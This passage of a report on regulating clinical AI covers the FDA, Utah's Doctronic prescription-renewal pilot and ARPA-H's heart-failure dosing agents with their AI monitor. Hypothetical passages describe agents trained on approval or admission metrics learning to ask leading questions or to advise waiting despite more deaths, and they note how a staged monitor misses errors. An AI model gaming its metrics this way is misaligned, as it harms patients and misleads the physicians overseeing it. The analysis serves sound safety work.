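The FDA does not rule out continuous learning. Staff at the webinar confirmed that the guidance on change control plans covers devices that update themselves automatically, and they urged companies to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

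Even so, no autonomous diagnostic device now on sale appears to learn in use. In 2019, Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA's commissioner, described IDx-DR as locked (Zagoudis, 2019), and its later numbered versions fit that description. MedDeviceGuide, a trade website, reports that most AI devices with FDA authorization are still locked. The insulin controller in CamAPS FX adjusts itself to its user, but it does not diagnose disease.

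The rules on monitoring may change before the devices do. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in everyday use, and Congress has since told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee the devices after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the FDA asks companies only for accuracy figures, a model like the cancer center's would look successful.

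## AI prescription renewal in Utah

American patients usually need a doctor or another licensed prescriber to renew a prescription that has run out of refills. In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic began a pilot in which software does most of the work of renewing prescriptions. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic built its system on a large language model. The system asks patients about their drug, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. Unlike the label that IDx-DR produces, a renewal is an order that a pharmacy fills.

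### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all sides have signed despite its title, sets out the procedure:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks that the name matches.
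3. The software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician.
4. The chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other drugs, recent changes in health and any lab tests that were due.
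5. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines, then approves the renewal or escalates the case to a physician.

Cases go to a physician if they fall outside the guidelines, look too complex or contain conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or remotely. Both the patient and the pharmacy must be in Utah, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*.

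The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, birth control pills, inhalers and blood thinners, as well as vitamins and melatonin. A later memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) lists the excluded groups: controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine lab monitoring.

### What the state has waived

Utah law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024, the legislature created the AI policy office and allowed it to suspend particular state rules for companies that want to test AI. The office does this through a contract called a regulatory mitigation agreement. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Statutes* (2024) require the agreement to limit how the company uses its AI.

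Doctronic's agreement took effect on October 24, 2025, for 12 months, and can be extended once by up to 12 more. The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreed procedure. It makes a similar promise to physicians who serve only as the named prescriber. Once physicians stop checking renewals in advance, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a doctor who had not looked at it.

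The agreement is not a finding that the software is safe, and it does not change federal law or injured patients' right to sue. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state cannot waive federal requirements, so a prescribing program may still need FDA authorization if it counts as a medical device.

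Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission (Perrone 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots.

### Three phases of physician review

In Phase 1, which covers the first 250 patients, a Utah physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase 2, which covers the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all its decisions afterward. In Phase 3, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

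The pilot was still in Phase 1 in August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, and the state does not appear to have announced a move to Phase 2. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in Phase 2, which contradicts the signed agreement unless the state has amended it.

Early coverage gave a different impression. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". The Utah Department of Commerce had encouraged this reading by calling the system autonomous and the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

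In Phase 1, the system has no clinical autonomy because a physician approves each renewal first. It would gain clinical autonomy when Phase 2 begins, even if its code stayed the same. In the AMA's terms, Phase 1 resembles Level I, where nothing happens until a physician agrees. The later phases are closer to Level III, where treatment goes ahead unless a physician intervenes.

### The first five months

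In May, the state published a data sheet on the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as the patient needing new lab work, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

News reports give their rate of agreement with the AI as either 91% or 97%. The first reviewing physician approved 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as lab results, and a second physician looked at the case. The 97% figure counts every renewal that at least one of the two physicians approved. For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

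| What the AI did | What the physicians decided | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalated the case | The physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalated the case | The physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

The 91% figure is the better estimate of how often a single doctor would have made the same decision. The 97% figure favors the AI because the second physicians saw only the cases where the first had hesitated, and they might have questioned some of the 655 approvals if they had checked those too. Part of the gap is ordinary disagreement between doctors. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another.

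Neither news account gives the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and Phase 1 was planned for 250 patients, so the percentages are probably based on a few hundred requests at most.

A bigger problem is that the physicians judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot didn't ask about a new diagnosis and the patient didn't mention it, the AI and the physician could both approve a dangerous renewal, and the data sheet would record agreement. The UK study of ChestLink had the same weakness.

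About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and its physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

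This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 250 patients in Phase 1 avoided serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level. Physicians could also stop bad renewals, so the record reflects the AI and the physicians together.

The state has begun an independent evaluation, but no results from it appear to be public yet. Doctronic told Perrone that it planned to publish peer-reviewed studies later in 2026.

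Adam Oskowitz, a physician who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often it had been overly cautious. Like moving a classifier's operating threshold, this involves a trade-off. It could prevent some of the 87 unnecessary escalations in the table but would probably also let through more renewals that a physician would question. Results from the more cautious version would then be a weaker guide to how the new one performs. In its data sheet, the state welcomes the caution for now.

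### The medical board's letter

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on April 20 to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it had started. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling a drug without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which are on the list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith said that when patients return after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

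The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the board's role was only advisory. They also argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal.

That last argument holds only for Phase 1. The board's main concern was renewal without a physician's reassessment, which the later phases would allow. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in support of strong safeguards and physician oversight. The AI office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

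### How much of the medical record the AI needs

In its May 6 memo, the office considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. A full record might also show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that she is pregnant, or that her doctor has told her to stop taking the drug.

The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their records or have a free remote appointment, but not require them to do either. If patients declined both, Doctronic would have to ask why. The office worried that a requirement would keep people out, and cited an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. That figure probably overstates how many people a requirement would keep out, because patients could have taken the free appointment instead of sharing records.

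The office also argued that existing ways of renewing prescriptions often use just as little information. A Utah pharmacist can give a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber, and doctors in busy clinics approve renewals from a queue, often with little review. The office conceded that the comparison is imperfect, since pharmacists talk to patients face to face and may know them, and missing information matters most in long-term treatment.

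Another of its reasons was that the drug list already left out the drugs for which a full record would matter most. The same memo weakens this argument by proposing that three drugs that prevent blood clots (apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel) should require current lab results and a physician visit after about 90 days. It also proposes similar checks for chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, and recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. The state has since removed a heart rhythm drug, so the doctors' criticism changed the pilot.

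### Evidence and liability

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised other problems in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. According to a Stanford summary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she found little evidence from before the launch and no plan for an independent evaluation. She also warned that patients could lose a prompt to see a doctor, since physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for checkups.

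Launching on such weak evidence is hard to defend. Doctronic's scientists compared their AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, and the top diagnosis matched in 81% of them. But that study tested diagnosis, and a renewal depends on noticing when a treatment is no longer suitable. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch.

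Mello also questioned who would pay for mistakes. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but Mello notes that courts have not yet settled how liability would work.

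The company's main defense is that patients are already harmed when they run out of medicine. Matt Pavelle, its other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. Easier renewals would help with only part of that 30%, which also includes people who can't afford their drugs. The AI office wrote in its early update that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Pavelle calls the first drug list "very conservative" and hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs later.

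### More AI prescribers

Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which approval for one modest use of AI quickly leads to larger ones. Utah has since approved Legion Health's AI to renew psychiatric drugs and Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's terms, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports Nolla's.

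| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may prescribe | Renewals of about 190 common drugs | Renewals of psychiatric drugs, except controlled substances and antipsychotics | First prescriptions and refills of acne treatments for the skin |
| Physicians review every case in advance | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
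| Agreement with physicians needed to move on | No figure set | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

Doctronic's 91% would miss both Nolla's and Legion's targets, and its 97% would meet only Nolla's, though the pilots may calculate agreement rates differently. Doctronic's agreement sets no target, so the move to Phase 2 depends on officials' judgment.

Nolla's AI makes a larger decision than Doctronic's because it selects a treatment the patient may never have used. But it can only choose from treatment plans that people approved in advance, and acne creams carry less risk than blood thinners.

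As of early October, two more Utah pilots had approval but had not begun: one from August AI for routine refills and one from Expect Fitness for pelvic floor exercise plans. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on to the state's experiment. The state has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 further proposals.

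Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, Perrone reports, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favors AI. Adam Meier, its health policy director, attributes much of the opposition to doctors' fears for their income. Those fears may account for some of it, but they do not explain why Utah's clinical advisers agreed that flecainide should be removed from Doctronic's list.

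### How much of an agent it is

Doctronic's system has more agency than IDx-DR or ChestLink. It is a simple clinical AI agent, meaning a system that uses tools to carry out care tasks in several steps. It looks up records and can follow up on a patient's answers. Doctronic calls it a "multi-agent" system, which means that several AI programs share the work and does not imply that any of them has goals.

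The system has little freedom, however, because people have fixed the topics it must cover and the few ways a request can end. On Chan and colleagues' list of characteristics, it would score fairly high on directness of impact once Phase 2 began. It would score low on underspecification and on long-term planning, since it makes no plans for the patient beyond the current request. In the two-by-two table of autonomy and agency, it is now in the top row, where a clinician reviews the result, and somewhat to the right of CADe software.

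Kenton and colleagues' test, which changes the consequences of a system's actions, gives a mixed result for Doctronic's system. Suppose a pharmacy in Salt Lake City starts dispensing the wrong pills. If patients reported new symptoms at their next renewal, the system would probably escalate their cases. IDx-DR could not respond even this much to the harmful eye clinic. But Doctronic's system would be following a rule people gave it about symptoms, and nothing in the agreed procedure would stop it from sending other patients' renewals to the same pharmacy. A doctor who had seen three such patients would probably call the pharmacy.

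The system would become more of an agent if Doctronic gave it an outcome to pursue and more ways to pursue it, but not if it only moved to Phase 3 or covered more drugs. For example, a system with the goal of keeping patients' blood pressure below a target might order tests, change doses and message patients who had stopped replying. Oskowitz already imagines Doctronic's AI ordering tests and analyzing the results, and a federal program is supporting agents that would adjust heart medication.

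Training could also give the system more agency without any new tools. The agreement calls for tracking the AI's approval rate, patient satisfaction and the time each renewal takes. If Doctronic trained the system to improve these numbers, the system could learn to word its questions so that patients gave reassuring answers. For example, asking "You haven't had any problems, have you?" would probably lead to more approvals than asking "Have you noticed any unusual bruising?"

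Doctronic's proposal mentions using clinical outcomes in training. Rewarding the system for fewer hospital admissions would be safer than rewarding it for completed renewals, but either reward would favor questions and decisions because of their effects on patients.

Physicians who saw only the reassuring answers would approve the renewals, so the agreement rate could rise while patients became less safe. To catch this, reviewers would have to read the chatbot's questions as well as the answers, and interview some patients themselves.

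## Heart-failure agents seeking FDA authorization

Doctronic's system in Utah can renew a prescription but can't change a dose. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal agency that funds ambitious medical research, is paying three companies to build AI agents that would change doses on their own for people with heart failure. Its program, called ADVOCATE, requires the companies to seek FDA authorization. The FDA would then be judging products that treat patients without a clinician approving each step and plan the treatment over days or weeks. These products would be autonomous in the medical sense and have far more agency than IDx-DR.

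In heart failure, the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up in the lungs and legs. About 7.7 million Americans have it, as Hodson reports in *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (2026). The standard treatment combines four classes of drugs. Clinicians start each one at a low dose and raise it over several months, checking blood pressure, kidney function and other lab results at every step.

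In patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were taking target doses of at least three of the four drug classes. Side effects and cost explain some of that gap, but a cardiologist who sees a patient twice a year can't make many small dose changes, while an agent could check on the patient every day. This is a stronger argument for the agents than the usual one, that 1,454 of the 3,143 US counties have no practicing cardiologist. Most of those counties are rural, so together they contain much less than half of the population.

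### The awards and the deadline

ARPA-H announced the awards in September 2026. The program has a budget of $62.7 million over four years, with up to $33.7 million in the first year. Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc will build the patient-facing agents, and Stanford University will build a second AI to supervise them. Duke University will test the agents at five health systems and at rural sites. Kaiser Permanente will plan how to use the agents across 21 medical centers and more than 260 clinics, and run randomized trials in everyday care. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will evaluate the results independently.

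The agents are meant to adjust appointments, medications, diet and exercise (ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* page). They would also read patients' records and write prescriptions (American Hospital Association, *ARPA-H announces program to develop and deploy AI tools*, 2026). The goal is for them to do anything a cardiologist could do over the phone, such as raising a dose, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, said ARPA-H started with heart failure partly because the FDA can authorize only products with a defined intended use (BenefitsPRO, *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care*, 2026).

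The companies must apply to the FDA within 24 months of receiving their contracts, by around September 2028. The FDA will work with the program throughout and help develop the rules for this kind of product. Because the FDA will have helped shape the applications it judges, the outside evaluation by Johns Hopkins is more important.

### Three ways to build the agent

| Company | What the agent does | Who or what controls treatment |
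|---|---|---|
| Atman Health | Talks to patients by phone and chat, choosing the questions most likely to be useful | A separate rules engine makes every clinical decision |
| Tempus AI | Adds continuous monitoring to Olivia, the company's patient app, with a deeper analysis when a patient's health changes | Not specified in ARPA-H's announcement |
| UpDoc | Talks to patients and proposes actions | Rules written by clinicians check each action before the agent carries it out |

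Atman and UpDoc both use a language model to talk with patients. The model is good at interpreting symptoms that patients describe in their own words, such as swollen ankles. Neither company lets it decide on treatment alone, because it can give different answers to the same question and its output sometimes includes made-up information.

At Atman, the language model interprets records and talks to patients, while the engine works from more than 9,000 written clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for raising or lowering doses. The engine always gives the same answer to the same facts, and it records the reasoning and evidence behind each recommendation. Hodson quotes Rahul Patel, the chief executive, as saying that this approach is slower than training a language model to do everything. Patel considers it necessary because he believes nobody should let a model act alone on reasoning that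 people can't examine.

UpDoc's rules system works more like a gatekeeper. For a dose change, the process might go like this:

1. The language model turns the conversation and the patient's records into a list of facts, such as her weight, symptoms and latest potassium result.
2. The agent proposes an action in a fixed format, such as doubling one drug for three days.
3. The rules system compares the proposal with the approved protocol, including the maximum dose and the lab results that would make the change unsafe.
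4. If every check passes, the change goes ahead. If one fails, the system blocks the change or sends it to a clinician.

In December 2025, the FDA cleared a simpler app from the company, UpDoc, for adults who take insulin for type 2 diabetes. A clinician sets the starting dose, the maximum dose, the glucose target and the rule for adjustments. Patients report their readings by voice or text, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. UpDoc bills the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The FDA's decision summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" because the agency judged the app substantially equivalent to an existing insulin product. The clearance therefore provides little evidence about an agent that manages several interacting heart drugs.

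The separation is weak at step 1 because the rules can only check the facts the language model gives them. If a patient mentions feeling faint when she stands up and the model leaves it out, the rules could approve a drug that lowers her blood pressure further. The rules also check only actions, but much of the agent's influence comes from conversation. If the agent tells a breathless patient to rest and see how she feels tomorrow, it may not have proposed any action for the rules to check.

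The design also limits the agents' agency. If fixed rules decide every dose, the dosing works much like an insulin pump with a fixed model, and the language model chooses only what to ask, when to ask it and how to explain the answer.

### An AI that supervises the agents

Stanford's system will monitor the agents after health systems start using them. It will check for unsafe recommendations and for out-of-distribution behavior, meaning behavior unlike anything in the data used to develop or test an agent. ARPA-H wants the monitoring system to work for any disease, so that hospitals could later use it with other agents.

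The system has three stages, and each needs more computing power than the one before. ARPA-H has published only a short description, so the examples here are illustrations:

- **Outlier filtering** picks out unusual cases, such as a dose change much larger than similar patients receive.
- **Rule-based screening** compares a case with written rules, such as a ban on raising a certain drug when potassium is high.
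- **A deep-research auditing agent** investigates the case and gives a reason for its verdict on each claim the clinical agent made. A clinician can then read those reasons and disagree with them.

Running the auditing agent on every message would be expensive, so the cheaper stages come first. But if each stage passes on only what looks suspicious, the system misses every unsafe recommendation that any stage misses. If 20 of 10,000 recommendations are unsafe and each of the three stages catches 90% of the unsafe ones that reach it, the system would catch about 15 of the 20.

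A mistake that an agent makes with nearly every patient would be especially hard to catch, since it would not be an outlier. The auditing agent could also share the clinical agent's blind spots if both use similar language models. According to Innolitics, the FDA has asked the industry whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could help monitor devices already on sale. They could probably do much of this monitoring, but people would still have to act on the alerts, as with ATMON.

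### An imagined week of care

The following hypothetical week illustrates how such an agent might treat a 68-year-old woman who takes 40 mg of a diuretic, a drug that makes the body get rid of extra fluid.

| Day | What happens | What the agent relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Monday morning | Her home scale reports 82 kg, up 2 kg in three days. The agent asks about breathlessness, swelling and missed pills. Her ankles are swollen, and she has taken all her pills. | Tools (the scale and her records) and memory (her usual weight) |
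| Monday evening | The agent proposes 80 mg of the diuretic for three days. The rules system checks her blood pressure and recent lab results and allows it. The agent books a blood test for Wednesday. | Planning (it times the test to show the effect of the new dose) |
| Wednesday | She weighs 81.7 kg, only slightly less, and goes for the blood test. | Feedback (her weight after the change) |
| Thursday | The test shows that her potassium has fallen below normal, and she now needs an extra pillow to breathe at night. The rules forbid another increase. The agent calls the heart failure nurse and sends a summary. | Feedback (the test and her symptoms) and tools (the phone and the records system) |
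| Friday | A cardiologist examines her and gives her a diuretic through a vein. The agent notes that the higher dose of tablets did not work. | Memory (for the next time her weight rises) |

IDx-DR's work would have ended after it gave the patient one result. This agent operates in a closed loop, because what it does on Thursday depends on how its Monday decision affected her. A mistake early in the week can also affect everything that follows. Rahul Deo, Atman's chief medical officer, told Hodson that "a single wrong adjustment" in heart failure can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

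One of ARPA-H's goals for the program is to reduce hospital admissions, which would be a natural target for a company. But admissions are also easy to reduce in ways that harm patients. On Thursday, the agent could have told the patient to try another pillow and weigh herself again the next day. Some patients given that advice would recover at home and some would die there, and neither group would count as admissions.

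Suppose a company tries two versions of its agent on 1,000 patients each. The version that calls the nurse early has 150 admissions and 40 deaths. The version that more often advises waiting has 130 admissions and 50 deaths. If the company scored them only on admissions, it would keep the second, just as scoring the radiotherapy model only on AUC would favor the deadlier version. An agent trained directly to reduce admissions could also learn to advise waiting more often, even if more patients died.

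Counting the days each patient spends alive and out of the hospital would remove most of this incentive, because a death would lower the score. Kaiser's randomized trials could also reveal the problem if they compare deaths as well as admissions.

### Why the usual device review fits poorly

A trial can measure how often each of IDx-DR's three possible results is right, but an agent can behave in too many ways to test each one. An agent that chose one of just 20 actions each day could follow 1.28 billion different sequences in a week, not counting anything it might say. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists other difficulties that the FDA sees in generative AI. Users can type anything, the same input can produce different outputs, and the product can change when its developer edits the instructions or an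 outside company updates the underlying model.

In its August discussion paper, the FDA considers evaluating these products somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, who also aren't tested on every possible patient. Developers would first run the finished product, rather than the language model alone, through standard tests in ten areas. One area, for agents, covers whether they plan within safe limits, detect when a tool has failed, and stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

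A developer would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The options include old patient records, trained actors playing patients, a prospective study, and shadow deployment, in which the product runs alongside normal care but nobody acts on its output. Atman plans a shadow study at one center before it applies for authorization. Such a study is safe but leaves a large gap in testing an agent. It would show the dose the agent proposed on Monday but not how the agent would handle the effects of that dose on Thursday.

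The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA applications, strongly favors this trade. A real argument for it is that trials can easily miss rare harm. If one dose change in 1,000 seriously injured someone, the chance of even one injury in a study of 500 changes would be only 39%. But monitoring finds such injuries only after they have happened to patients. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, writes that the FDA has offered similar trades for other devices but has been reluctant to make them in practice.

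Formal FDA policy on agents may be years away. The agency proposes no separate framework for them and asks only whether they need extra evaluation and oversight, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington notes that after the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices, the agency took years to issue its main guidance and set policy through individual decisions in the meantime. The same could happen with agents if the FDA receives the ADVOCATE applications in 2028 before it has rules in place.

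### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already letting some AI products reach patients without authorization through a pilot called TEMPO, which began taking applications in January 2026. The pilot covers digital health devices in general, including some that use generative AI. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* page, the agency may decline to enforce certain requirements, such as authorization before sale. In return, the manufacturer collects data on patient outcomes and is expected to apply for authorization later. The devices must be for use in a new Medicare payment program for chronic diseases, and the FDA expects to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four disease areas.

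Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, became the pilot's first participant in July. The FDA states in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not evaluated whether the pilot's devices work for these uses. Three more participants had joined by late August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. They include Limbic, whose AI voice agent gives cognitive behavioral therapy to people with depression or anxiety, and Cadence Solutions, whose software helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs.

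The heart-failure agents could not use this route as it stands. Heart failure is not on the pilot's list of conditions, and the devices have to support treatment that a clinician supervises. The FDA also excludes anything with the potential for serious risk to patients, and it would be hard to argue that an agent that changes heart drugs by itself has no such potential.

### Who answers for the agent

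The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, many of them about responsibility, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The FDA had asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others should divide the work of monitoring these products. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers answered that technology companies should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, as Vaidya reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026).

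MedTech Dive reports that hospitals and medical groups made the same argument in an earlier round of comments to the FDA, saying that manufacturers should do the monitoring. A trade group for device makers replied that locked models may not need any monitoring after sale, though models that keep learning might. In the UK, researchers had to reset a mammography AI's threshold at new sites, which suggests that even locked models need monitoring.

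Businesses have been more concerned with how strict the rules will be. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for objective criteria and task-specific tests. It also objects to treating a product as riskier just because patients use it directly, and wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. By that standard, an agent that changes doses without such review would still be among the riskiest products.

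The providers have the better case on monitoring, because only the developer can pool data from every hospital and fix the model. It is harder to decide who should compensate an injured patient, which courts usually settle under state law. Digital Diagnostics could accept liability for IDx-DR's misdiagnoses because the program performs one narrow task. In the imagined week, the fault might be a symptom the language model missed, a mistake in the rules the clinicians wrote, or a nurse's failure to act on Thursday's call.

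Doctors would be more likely to become "liability sinks" with an agent, since they may learn of a decision only after the patient has taken the drug. Records like Atman's, which show what the engine checked and why, would at least help people find where an error began.

### The patient and the doctor

ARPA-H calls the agent a "new, digital member of the clinical care team" and expects patients to trust it. Someone with heart failure might talk to it every day and to a cardiologist twice a year. Some patients would probably tell it things they would be embarrassed to tell a doctor. But the cardiologist would increasingly know them through the agent's summaries, and could lose the chance to notice that a patient has become confused or stopped taking her pills because she can't afford them.

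Patients would also need to know that they are talking to an AI. MedTech Dive reports that at a 2024 meeting of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano cited a survey in which about 91% of patients wanted to be told when AI was involved in their care. The committee agreed that telling them may be important.

Trust could become a hazard, because a patient who has had months of good advice from an agent may follow its one bad suggestion without calling anyone. The FDA's proposed tests are meant to detect this kind of overreliance and coercive language, though a short test can't reproduce a months-long relationship. For patients in a county without a cardiologist, the alternative may be no regular specialist care, and some of them would reasonably accept these risks.
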